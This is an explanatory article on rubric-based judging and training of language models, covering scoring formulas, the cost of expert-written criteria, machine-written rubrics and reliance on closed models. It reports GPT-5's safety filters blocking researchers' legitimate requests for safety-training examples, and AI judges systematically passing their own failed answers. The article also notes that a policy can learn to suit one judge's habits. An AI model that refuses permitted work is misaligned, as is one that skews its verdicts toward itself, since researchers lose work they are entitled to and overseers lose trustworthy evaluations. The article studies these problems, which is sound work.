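# Who writes the rubric? Why rubric-based judging depends on human experts and closed AI models, and how criteria can be generated automatically

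## What is a rubric, and where do people and closed models enter the process?

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria for scoring a piece of work. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to grade essays and exam answers consistently. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now use rubrics to grade what a model writes. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric by four properties: the criteria are explicit, they have a structure, they split quality into independent parts, and a grader can verify each part separately.

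A criterion is one item in a rubric, usually a statement that an answer either meets or doesn't. The judge is the model that reads an answer and decides which criteria it meets; many papers call it a verifier or a grader. A rubric generator is a model that writes the rubric.

Most criteria have come from paid experts, such as physicians writing criteria for medical questions, or from closed models. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service and on the owner's terms, whereas anyone can download and run an open-weight model. How far developers can do without either source depends on what exactly the experts and closed models do.

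### From criteria to a score

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether he may take ibuprofen. Here is an invented rubric for that question, with the judge's verdicts on two answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| States the bleeding risk | +10 | met | met |
| Refers him to a pharmacist or doctor | +5 | met | not met |
| Names a usual alternative with its limits | +4 | not met | met |
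| Gives an ibuprofen dose without a warning | −8 | not met | met |
| Sum of the weights of met criteria | | 15 | 6 |
| Score (sum divided by 19) | | 0.79 | 0.32 |

The last criterion describes a fault, so meeting it costs points. The general formula is:

score = sum of (weight × verdict) over all criteria ÷ sum of the positive weights

The verdict is 1 for a met criterion and 0 otherwise. The 19 is the sum of the positive weights, 10, 5 and 4. An answer that meets all three positive criteria and avoids the fault scores 1. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for rubric judging built around this formula, which clips the result to stay between 0 and 1.

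HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, uses the same ratio, with weights from −10 to +10. Published accounts of it differ on clipping. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) clips every answer's score at zero, while *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) allows negative scores for single answers and clips only the average. An answer that gave only the ibuprofen dose would get −8/19, or −0.42, before clipping. Its average with Answer A would be 0.39 under the first rule and 0.18 under the second.

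Other scoring schemes give different numbers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) phrases each fault as something to avoid and divides the points earned by the total of all weights. The fourth criterion then becomes "does not give an ibuprofen dose without a warning" (+8), and the denominator rises to 27. Answer A gets 0.85, Answer B gets 0.52, and a bare "I don't know" gets 0.30 because it avoids the fault. *RubricArmor* (2026) uses equal weights, so the score is the share of criteria met. Rubric scores from different papers may therefore not be directly comparable, even for similar answers.

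Verdicts can also have more than two levels. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, the judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the score is then converted to a fraction of the maximum. *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) starts with three verdicts (satisfied, partly satisfied, unsatisfied) and reduces them to two, following the principle of "no reward unless fully satisfied".

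A simpler method than using a rubric is to ask a judge for one overall grade. Rao and Callison-Burch send each criterion to the judge in a separate call, because a judge that marks several qualities together tends to let its view of one affect its marks for the others. Separate verdicts also show what an answer got wrong and let a developer find the criteria on which judges are unreliable.

### Evaluation and training

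In evaluation, a rubric is used to measure a finished model. The model answers a set of prompts, the judge scores the answers, and the average score is the model's result. Such scores can also be used to train a model through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different behaviours and an algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The model being trained is called the policy. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines a language model's policy as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. The goal of training is to find the distribution with the highest expected score.

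In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the judge scores each one. The algorithm then raises the probability of answers that scored above the rest of their group and lowers the probability of those that scored below. If the group held only Answers A and B, the policy would move toward A. Since only differences within the group count, a criterion contributes nothing to the update if every answer meets it or none does, even if the criterion is correct.

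A reward model is any model whose scores or preferences supply this training signal. The older kind is trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the better one, until it scores the preferred answer higher. A judge with a rubric can also serve as a reward model.

Developers turned to rubrics because the best training signal available covers only some tasks. For mathematics and code, a program can check the answer. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes checkers that run unit tests on the code or compare the final result with a known solution, then return pass or fail without a person reading anything. But a checker needs a specification or a known answer, and the warfarin question has no single string that a program could match. According to Lambert, rubrics emerged in late 2024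 and 2025 as a way to get nearly verifiable criteria for prompts like that. Gunjal and colleagues point out that the automatic check is a special case of a rubric, with only one criterion.

Developers combine these methods. The technical report for *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), an open model, describes rule-based checkers for logic, instruction following and code, along with a rubric judge for research reports.

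Learned reward models could already score open-ended answers, so the lack of a checker can't fully explain the use of rubrics. Another reason is that a person can read a rubric and object to a specific criterion. By contrast, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) note in *Constitutional AI* that training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of preference labels, too many for anyone to feasibly summarise.

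### One list for every prompt, or a new list each time

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic developed to make models less harmful, is the main early example of training with explicit criteria. Bai and colleagues wrote a single list of roughly ten plain-language principles and used it for every prompt. In the first stage, a model answered prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, criticised its own answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it. The researchers repeated this several times and then trained a model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers to a harmful prompt according to a principle. The researchers trained a reward model on these preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

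Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. Ten sentences had therefore replaced a large labelling effort for harmlessness, but Bai and colleagues still used human labels for helpfulness.

A fixed list of principles apparently doesn't need to be very specific to cover broad traits of behaviour. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) reduced the list to a single principle, doing what is best for humanity, and the resulting reward model discouraged the targeted bad traits almost as well as one built on principles written specifically against them.

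That result doesn't carry over to questions whose answers need specific content. "Is the answer harmful?" applies to any reply, but "states the bleeding risk" is useless for a question about tax. A fixed criterion such as "contains correct information" technically covers the warfarin case, but the judge then has to supply the medical knowledge that a specific rubric would contain. Gunjal and colleagues found that training with a fixed generic list produced a worse policy than training with rubrics written for each prompt, and they attribute this to generic criteria missing requirements and common errors.

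Lambert reproduces a real per-prompt rubric for a request from a museum curator who wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The first criteria are specific to that request and require exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period. The later ones, on clarity, precision and consistent formatting, would suit almost any prompt. A good part of a per-prompt rubric may therefore be boilerplate, and the prompt-specific criteria are the expensive part to write.

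Some approaches fall in between. *Health-SCORE* (2026) uses 29 fixed criteria for the whole field of health, and Lambert describes a common practice of starting from a general rubric for a domain and adding detail for each prompt. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) puts the whole range into one notation. A constitution is a prior distribution over criteria, P(R), chosen before anyone has seen a prompt. A per-prompt rubric is a draw from P(R | x), the distribution given the prompt x. The notation is useful mainly because it represents fixed and per-prompt lists as the same kind of object at different levels of detail.

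Per-prompt rubrics take much more labour than a fixed list, though. A fixed list takes the same work to write for a hundred prompts as for a million, but per-prompt rubrics need new writing for every task, so the supply of experts, or access to a closed model, starts to limit how many can be written.

### Four jobs

People or closed models may do four jobs in rubric-based judging: write the criteria, supply the evidence behind them, apply them to answers, and check that they are valid. A claim that a method "needs no experts" can therefore mean several things. Shan and Shao's formal scheme separates the rubric generator from the judge, which covers writing and applying the criteria. Supplying evidence and checking validity are easier to overlook, and methods said to need no experts often still rely on people for them.

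**Writing** the rubric is the visible job, and physicians did it for HealthBench. A generator can also do it from instructions, and *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) gives a template for this. The template instructs the generator to break the user's question into criteria, rather than answer it, so that a judge can mark each criterion separately as yes, partly or no. The criteria should overlap little, so that one error isn't penalized twice, and an answer should not be able to meet them just by being long or stuffed with keywords.

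**Supplying the evidence** means providing whatever the criteria rest on. A physician draws on training and practice, but a generator that sees only the prompt has only what it learned in training, so many methods give it something more. Gunjal and colleagues had closed OpenAI models derive criteria from reference answers, which are assumed to be good. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a generator on pairs of reports that people have compared, and rewards it when its rubric gives the preferred report the higher score. This replaces writing criteria by hand with comparing reports, which still takes human work but may be cheaper per item.

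**Applying** the criteria is the largest job by volume. Suppose a training set has 20,000 prompts with 16 answers each, about the scale Gunjal and colleagues worked at, and every prompt has four criteria like the warfarin ones. Someone has to write 80,000 criteria, and the judge has to give 1.28 million verdicts in a single pass through the data. Experts could conceivably write that many criteria, though it would be expensive, but a model has to do the judging.

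The score also depends on how the judge reads the rubric, even when experts wrote it and it stays fixed. In February and March 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch had two closed models judge the same research reports against 931 criteria that AI researchers had written for 65 questions. The reports by OpenAI's Deep Research averaged 0.62 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 0.77 with Gemini 3 Flash. The two judges ranked the three systems in the same order, but they gave the same verdict on a criterion only 78.5% of the time.

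Some developers train a cheaper judge to apply rubrics. The Step-DeepResearch team had a strong model score reports against rubrics and trained a smaller judge on its verdicts, since calling the large model dozens of times per report would have cost too much. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does the same with several frontier models, using their median score for each criterion. The large models are then not called during the training run, but their verdicts still influence it because the small judge learned to reproduce them. A single model can also write and apply the rubric in one step. DeepSeek-GRM, the reward model in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), is prompted to state criteria and weights for the query at hand and then score the answers by them.

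**Checking** means finding out whether the criteria measure what they are supposed to measure. A generated rubric can look sensible and still reward the wrong answers, so someone has to compare it with an outside standard. *Rubricon* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, on 1,204 HealthBench prompts with machine-written rubrics, then tested it on 500 other prompts against physicians' criteria. Even though the training rubrics were machine-written, the study needed the physicians' criteria to find out whether the training had worked. The same closed model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, judged the answers in both phases. That is fair for comparing one set of generated rubrics with another, but a model that had merely learned to suit this judge's habits would score well in both training and testing.

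## Why can experts not write enough rubrics?

OpenAI had 262 physicians write the criteria for the benchmark HealthBench, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. They produced 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation, as Zheng, Li and colleagues report in *ClinConsensus* (2026). Divided evenly, that is 19 conversations and 185 criteria per physician. HealthBench is one of the largest published sets of expert rubrics, but it covers a single field and has about a quarter as many prompts as Gunjal and colleagues used for training.

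For *PRBench*, a smaller equivalent in law and finance, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks (about six each) and 19,356 criteria. The lawyers all held a law degree, and the finance experts needed a master's degree, the CFA qualification or at least six years of experience.

In PRBench, experts weighted each criterion in two steps. They first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole number within that level's range. The idea is that people assign levels more consistently than bare numbers. In one task, about how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock, defining the ratio correctly earns 10 points and explaining how to swap collateral for safer assets earns 7. Faults carry negative weights down to −10.

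A second expert in the field then reviewed and edited each rubric, and software checked that the criteria followed the format rules. Finally, an independent expert marked each finished criterion "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether it was well constructed, accurate and relevant. This expert agreed 93.9% of the time. The rate is good, but agreeing was easy because the expert only had to accept criteria that someone else had written. It doesn't show that the two experts would have written the same list, or that the list was complete. If the rate holds for the whole set, an independent expert would reject about 1,200 of the criteria.

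*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took over 2,800 hours of human labour to produce 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria. One expert drafted each question and its rubric, a second sent it back for changes until both were satisfied, and a third reviewed the final version. That is about 28 hours per question, or more than an hour per criterion, although the total covers the whole benchmark and not only the rubric writing.

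*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI systems can reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each rubric is a tree in which broad requirements split into narrower ones until each can be marked pass or fail. The 20 trees contain 8,316 of these pass-or-fail requirements in total, and the largest tree has 1,963. Two research engineers drafted each tree, and one of the original paper's authors then corrected it over several rounds. Each rubric and its sheet of clarifications took "many tens of hours" of labour over multiple weeks.

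### The study of 823 clinical encounters

The best data on cost come from a kind of rubric that is much quicker to write. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested Hyperscribe, a product that listens to a medical visit and updates the patient's chart. They collected 823 cases, 736 from real visits by 168 patients and 87 synthetic. Each case contains a transcript, the note as it stood when recording began, and the patient's history.

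For each case, two clinicians from a pool of 20 independently wrote a rubric. Each clinician read the case, compared three to five notes from different versions of Hyperscribe, picked the best and the worst, and then wrote weighted criteria for what a good note should contain. Every rubric had to include one criterion on completeness and one on not repeating what was already in the chart. The median rubric had five criteria.

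Shah and colleagues then checked whether each rubric captured its author's own judgement. A model used the rubric to score the best and worst notes three times each. They accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. For example, a rubric would pass if the best note scored 80, 85 and 90 and the worst scored 60, 70 and 78, but it would fail if one of the worst note's scores was 81.

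This is a sensible test, but only 3,060 of the 5,797 rubrics the clinicians created passed it, and the study used 1,646. (The cost figures use a slightly different count of 3,108 accepted rubrics.) On the rubrics used, the median gap between the best and worst notes was 82.9%. The gap is large partly because the researchers had already thrown out rubrics that failed to separate the two notes.

They also had o3, an OpenAI model, write one rubric per case from the same transcript, note and history. The o3 rubrics did not have to pass the best-against-worst test. Based on the described inputs, o3 also had less information than the clinicians, because it didn't see the competing notes they had compared.

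The clinicians' rubrics cost far more than o3's. The clinicians logged 919 hours over five months, including time spent reading cases and ranking notes, or 17.7 minutes per accepted rubric. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is about $29.50 each. If only the 1,646 rubrics actually used are counted, each took 33 minutes and cost $56. The 823 o3 rubrics cost about $14 in total, or $0.02 each.

### Did the cheap rubrics agree with the clinicians?

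To compare the rubrics, Shah and colleagues used seven successive versions of Hyperscribe to generate ten notes each for every case. A model scored the notes with each of the two clinicians' rubrics and with o3's, which gave three rankings of the same ten notes.

They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. Ten notes form 45 pairs, and tau is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the number in opposite orders, divided by 45. It is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means that about 35 of the 45 pairs are in the same order under both rubrics, and 0.39 means about 31.

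| Version of Hyperscribe | Median score | Median tau, clinician and clinician | Median tau, clinician and o3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Baseline | 84.0% | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| 2. New prompts and guardrails | 83.9% | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 3. Structured parameters | 83.6% | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4. Section-based detection | 83.3% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 5. Latest models | 94.7% | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 6. Switching models to save money | 94.8% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
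| 7. Shorter prompts | 94.3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |

In the first four versions, clinicians agreed with each other clearly more than they agreed with o3, but in the last three, o3 matched or beat the second clinician. This may not mean that a two-cent rubric is now as good as a $29.50 one.

Shah and colleagues caution against that reading. By version 5, scores had bunched near the maximum, and at least a quarter were 100%. When ten notes are all nearly perfect, their order depends on tiny differences, so any two rubrics will agree less. This effect, which they call ceiling compression, explains why agreement between clinicians fell. They also stress that similar rankings don't make two rubrics clinically equivalent, because the rubrics may prefer the same note for different reasons.

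The researchers don't think the ceiling explains everything, since it should also have lowered agreement with o3, but that agreement rose slightly. They attribute the rise to better model-written rubrics. This is hard to reconcile with the design, because if o3 wrote only one rubric per case, the same 823 rubrics scored all seven versions and only the notes changed. Another possible explanation is that the clinicians aimed their criteria at faults in the notes they had compared, and the newer notes no longer had those faults, but the study can't show which explanation is right.

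The first four versions are therefore probably the better test of the rubrics, because the notes still differed enough to rank. On those versions, o3 was behind by 0.13 to 0.16, which is a real but fairly small deficit for something over a thousand times cheaper.

Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the clinicians' work, and four of the authors are its employees or contractors. The other five authors were among the clinicians evaluating the product. The company benefits if its product appears to improve and if cheap evaluation appears sound. The task is also narrow, because these rubrics check whether a note faithfully records a conversation, and the transcript is available for comparison. It is unclear whether o3 would do as well on criteria for medical advice.

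### What 100,000 prompts would cost

At 17.7 minutes each, 100,000 expert rubrics would take 29,500 hours and cost $2.95 million. The o3 rubrics would cost about $2,000. A large AI company could afford the expert rubrics, but most university groups could not. The 20 clinicians would also need over 13 years to write them at the pace they kept up in the study.

This is close to a best case. The clinicians wrote about five criteria per case, could start from a rubric already partly filled in, and didn't have to invent the cases. Half of them also reported getting faster with practice, so a bigger project might do a little better. Other expert sets took far more work per prompt:

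| Rubric set | Criteria per prompt | Expert hours per prompt | Hours for 100,000 prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues | 5 (median) | 0.3 | 29,500 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 30 | 10 to 20 | 1 to 2 million |
| Sharma and colleagues | 26 | 28 | 2.8 million |
| Starace and colleagues | 416 | "many tens" | over 2 million |

These figures aren't directly comparable. The Chinese medical cases in ClinConsensus, for example, each took 8 to 16 hours to write and 2 to 4 to review, but physicians wrote the case itself as well as its rubric. The differences still matter for any budget. At $100 an hour, the ResearchRubrics rate would raise the cost from $2.95 million to about $280 million.

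Hourly pay also varies. Zheng and colleagues estimate that building their 2,500 cases cost around 1.6 million yuan. Based on their own estimates of hours, that is only 40 to 46 yuan, or roughly $6, per physician-hour. They describe the cost as an order-of-magnitude figure, and either the cost or the hours estimate is probably quite inaccurate.

Experts can reuse some criteria across prompts. In ClinConsensus, about 42% of the 75,000 criteria appear in only one case, and about 60% appear in at most 20 cases. The remaining 40% or so are common items, on topics such as safety and clear communication, which an expert could write once. This might cut the work by a third or so, but it would probably reduce the cost by less, since case-specific criteria cost more to write.

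### What money doesn't fix

Some rubrics need the help of a particular person. Starace and colleagues wanted an original author of each paper to work on its rubric, and they had to approach 42 authors to get 20. They also found it hard to train other people to write rubrics to their standard. Senior reviewers are scarce too. In the largest group of ClinConsensus contributors, 19 senior physicians checked the work of 100 others, so hiring more writers would soon have meant finding more senior physicians to check their work.

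One way to ease the shortage is to define "expert" more broadly. Sharma and colleagues define an expert as someone with a strong background in science or technology who is skilled at designing tasks, but who need not specialize in the topic of each question. Their contributors worked only on fields they knew. This standard is reasonable for everyday research questions, but it would be too low for cancer treatment or tax law. Other projects keep the specialists and ask them only to edit or vote on criteria, so they can cover more criteria in the same number of hours.

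Hiring more experts also doesn't make them agree. In PRBench, two experts graded the same answers to 101 tasks against fixed criteria. Their agreement was 0.589 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Akyürek and colleagues also tested models as judges, and two of them, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, agreed with the experts slightly more, at about 0.60.

These professionals accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid, but agreed much less on whether a given answer met them. The clinicians in the Hyperscribe study, who wrote their rubrics separately, disagreed about how to rank notes even before scores neared the maximum. Some of this disagreement comes from carelessness or vague wording, which more review can reduce, and some is legitimate difference of opinion. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that many other versions of their rubrics would be equally valid. An expert rubric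 is therefore one of several defensible standards, and paying for a second one may produce a conflict that somebody has to resolve.

Revising rubrics is also slow. As the policy improves in training, human writers would have to keep replacing criteria that every answer now meets, and each PaperBench rubric took weeks to produce. Criteria can quickly become too easy. In the Hyperscribe study, one upgrade to newer models raised the median score from 83% to 95%. Clinicians would have to write harder criteria to separate the newer notes well.

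Having a model revise the criteria can lower agreement with human graders. Sharma and colleagues had a model rewrite their experts' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, hoping to make them clearer. When Gemini 2.5 Pro judged reports from Google's research agent in 2025, its agreement with human graders fell from 0.76 with the experts' criteria to 0.56 with the rewritten ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rewriting had probably changed the meaning of some criteria. Short examples in the experts' own criteria did help a little, since agreement was 0.73 without them.

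### When the models catch up

Experts' rubrics are most useful when the experts know more than the model, and in some fields it is no longer obvious that they do. Zheng and colleagues asked physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals to answer 285 of the ClinConsensus cases. Other physicians judged that the answers met 34% of the criteria. With GPT-5.1 as judge, eleven models from 2025 and 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, met between 40% and 52% of the criteria on the full set of cases.

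This comparison isn't fair, because the samples and graders differ. Two of the differences put the models at a disadvantage. On a shared set of answers, GPT-5.1 graded more strictly than the physicians, marking 37% of criteria as met while two groups of physicians marked 51% and 54%. Zheng and colleagues had also removed the cases on which earlier models scored above 50%. Other differences favor the models. They tend to write long answers, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion, while busy physicians may leave out things they know.

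Physicians may still be able to write rubrics for these models, because judging an answer is often easier than producing one. The rubric writers had hours per case, guidelines to consult and a colleague to check the result, and they produced lists of criteria that no model came close to meeting in full. But a rubric gives no credit for a correct point that its writer didn't think to include. Experts may also struggle to say which of two strong answers is better. One clinician in the Hyperscribe study described looking for "a distinction without meaningful difference".

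Experts have outperformed models on some tasks. In PaperBench, the best of three attempts by people with doctoral training in machine learning scored 41% on three papers after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 scored 27%. That was in early 2025, and o1 is now an old model, so this lead may not have lasted.

### Why training needs so many more

However, a rubric only has to be written once. Shah and colleagues paid for 919 hours and then scored seven versions of Hyperscribe, or about 131 hours per version. An eighth version would have needed only model calls. Akyürek and colleagues scored 20 models on PRBench, and anyone can now add another without hiring a lawyer. For a fixed benchmark, the expert cost per model falls with each model scored, and a few hundred or a few thousand good rubrics may be enough.

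A benchmark's rubrics can't be reused indefinitely. Once a benchmark is public, later models may have seen it in training, which is why Akyürek and colleagues kept a set of tasks private. Models can also score so close to the maximum that the benchmark no longer separates them. But a developer can get years of use from a benchmark before either problem forces a rewrite. Starace and colleagues suggest that a more reliable judge could work with broader criteria, so experts would have fewer to write and the next benchmark could be cheaper.

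Reusing rubrics helps training much less than it helps benchmarking. A developer can reuse training rubrics for a second policy, which saves some of the cost, but the training set has to be far larger than a benchmark because the policy needs practice on many kinds of prompt and tends to overfit a small collection. All 5,000 HealthBench conversations would make only a modest training set. Adding a field, such as tax law after medicine, means finding new experts and writing thousands more rubrics. The developer also has to keep benchmark prompts, including HealthBench's, out of the training set, or the benchmark scores become much less meaningful.

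## What is lost by relying on closed models instead?

Expert rubrics are slow and expensive to write, so developers usually get their criteria from a model, often a closed one. Many also pay for a closed model to do the judging. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) say in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that training often relies on either a proprietary service or a local judge with at least seven billion parameters.

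Published projects divide the work differently. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models that can apply any rubric a user supplies. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trained AI agents to use tools safely. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) trained small models on medical and scientific questions, with ordinary GRPO as the baseline. *RubricEM* (2026) covers agents that work through long tasks in stages, and compares their costs with those of DR Tulu, an earlier system for training research agents.

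| Project | Who wrote the criteria | Who applied them for training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anugraha and colleagues | GPT-4.1 mini, templates and existing datasets | DeepSeek-R1 (open-weight) |
| Loye and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | Programs, plus a small open-weight model for refusals |
| Rezaei and colleagues, baseline | An existing machine-written set | GPT-4o mini |
| *RubricEM* | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3 Flash |
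| DR Tulu | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini |

The GPT and Gemini models are closed. In R3, GPT-4.1 mini wrote rubrics only for examples that required a 1-to-5 score and didn't already have a rubric. It also generated wrong answers for datasets that had only right ones, and shortened DeepSeek-R1's longest explanations before the reward models were trained on them.

### Why judging costs more than writing

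Suppose a developer has 10,000 prompts, the policy writes eight answers to each, and every rubric has ten criteria. The generator writes 10,000 rubrics, and in one pass through the prompts the judge gives 10,000 × 8 × 10 = 800,000 verdicts. That takes 800,000 calls with one call per criterion, or 80,000 if the judge marks a whole rubric at once. The developer can reuse the rubrics in the next pass, but the judge has to mark the policy's new answers.

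Real training runs need more judge calls. Rezaei and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt in each of five passes, so their baseline needed 80 judge calls per prompt, even though each call scored an answer against the whole rubric. This came to about 1.0 million calls for 12,519 medical prompts and 1.6 million for 19,806 science prompts.

The bill can still be modest. Rao and Callison-Burch paid about $12 for the judging in a small training run of 50 steps. With 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, the judge scored 12,800 answers, for about a tenth of a cent each. At the same rate, judging the million medical answers would cost about $940. Writing the 12,519 rubrics would cost about $250 at two cents each, the cost of o3's clinical rubrics. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different tasks and judges, but a university group could afford either amount.

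The cost rises quickly with a better judge, longer answers or more runs. *RubricEM* lists GPT-4.1 at five times the per-token price of GPT-4.1 mini. Rezaei and colleagues trained four models in each of two fields, which adds up to about 10 million judge calls for the baseline alone. They say that because of this expense, most of their results come from a single run of each setup. The cost of judging can therefore make results less reliable, because researchers can't afford to repeat runs and check how much the results vary.

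Calling an outside service also slows training. Each update has to wait for the scores, so slow replies, rate limits and failed calls leave the developer's hardware idle.

There are several ways to reduce the judging:

- **Mark more at once.** *RubricEM* has the judge score all the stages of an attempt in one call, at an estimated 60–70% less than DR Tulu's method, which sends the same long attempt again for each rubric. The judge's marks may then influence one another, though.
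- **Ask about fewer criteria.** Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design. A network reads each criterion and predicts how hard it is to meet and how well it separates good answers from bad ones. The judge then marks only a selection of the criteria. They report fewer judge requests and results competitive with ordinary GRPO.
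- **Write criteria that a program can check.** GPT-5.1 wrote the rubrics for Loye and colleagues, but nearly all of the criteria concern things like whether the agent called a forbidden tool. Programs could therefore score most of every attempt without calling a model. This wouldn't work for a criterion such as "explains the risk clearly".
- **Remove the judge.** Rezaei and colleagues show the rubric to a frozen copy of the policy. They then train the policy, which sees only the prompt, to match the copy's probabilities for each next word or word fragment.

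The method without a judge did about as well as the baseline, GRPO with GPT-4o mini as judge. It raised scores by an average of 6.1 percentage points on medical questions and 4.9 on science, compared with 5.9 and 4.5 for the baseline. However, it can only teach a model what the model could already do when given the rubric. It also needs the rubrics, and GPT-5.4 still judged the final results.

### Terms, access and private data

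The large providers' terms have generally forbidden customers from using a model's outputs to build a competing model. Rubrics and verdicts the model writes are outputs, so a developer who trains a general-purpose chatbot on them may breach those terms. It is less clear how the ban applies to a hospital training a narrow model for its own use.

Providers object to this kind of use. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published in February 2026, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, made over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to extract its capabilities. These allegedly included rubric-based grading, with Claude acting as a reward model for reinforcement learning. Anthropic is describing a competitor, though it says that it traced the traffic through network addresses and request data. The total also includes other kinds of request, so it doesn't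 show how much grading took place.

A total of 150,000 exchanges is small for rubric training. The medical baseline run by Rezaei and colleagues made more than six times as many judge calls. So a provider can't identify a competitor from the number of grading requests alone, and measures against competitors could also affect academic researchers.

Safety filters can restrict access too. Loye and colleagues wanted to train a model for comparison on examples of agents responding safely to risky requests. GPT-5.1's filters blocked requests for these examples more often than Gemini 2.5 Flash's did, which was one reason they used Gemini. Such filters are a problem for safety research because the material researchers need often resembles the material the filters are meant to block.

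An owner can also change or retire a closed model. This matters less for writing rubrics than for judging, because a published rubric remains usable after the model that wrote it is gone, while each training run produces new answers that the model must judge. If OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o mini, nobody could repeat the medical baseline exactly, even with the original prompts and rubrics. Replacing the judge can also change the scores a lot, as Rao and Callison-Burch found with their two judges of research reports. With an open-weight judge, researchers can keep a copy of the exact version they used.

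Relying on closed models also rules out some work with private data. A model can't write or apply a rubric for a clinical note without seeing the patient's records, and a hospital or law firm that can't send such records to an outside company can't use a closed model. Some organizations can solve this with a contract, but running an open-weight model on their own machines avoids sending the records at all.

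### Do judges favor their own answers?

A judge may prefer answers that it or a related model wrote. Splitting the judgement into yes-or-no criteria might be expected to prevent this, since each criterion leaves less room for taste. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with nine open-weight and three closed models, each of which both answered the prompts and judged the answers.

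On two of the benchmarks, a program could check whether an answer met each criterion. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, with each hidden test used as a criterion. Pombal and colleagues measured how often the judge marked failed criteria as met. They then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for answers from unrelated models. For example, a judge that wrongly passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5.

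On LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5, 6.0 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge on this benchmark, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio is high partly because it rarely passed other models' failures, so a ratio of 20 doesn't mean it passes nearly everything it writes.

Another possible explanation is that a strong model's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had marked them. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups and was zero in the easiest. For gpt-oss-120b, the ratio fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, so difficulty may explain more of its result. The IFEval evidence is weaker. Eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but only two of these results were statistically significant.

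No program can determine the right verdicts on HealthBench, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges. After each judge's general leniency or strictness was subtracted, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, which could easily change the order of leading models in a ranking. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model from Google, overrated its own by 10.9 points. But several small judges from other model families also overrated Gemma's answers, by 3 to 5 points, so part of the 10.9 probably comes from failing to notice weak answers rather than from favoring its own.

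Some models showed almost no self-preference on HealthBench, such as Qwen 3 235B, which overrated itself by only 0.2 points. But Qwen, unlike GPT-5, was one of the five judges that set the standard, which pulls its figure toward zero, so the results don't show that open-weight judges are fairer. Self-preference was stronger for criteria that describe faults and for topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

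A majority vote of five judges from different families reduced the bias on IFEval without eliminating it. This is practical for a benchmark, but in training it would multiply the number of judge calls by five.

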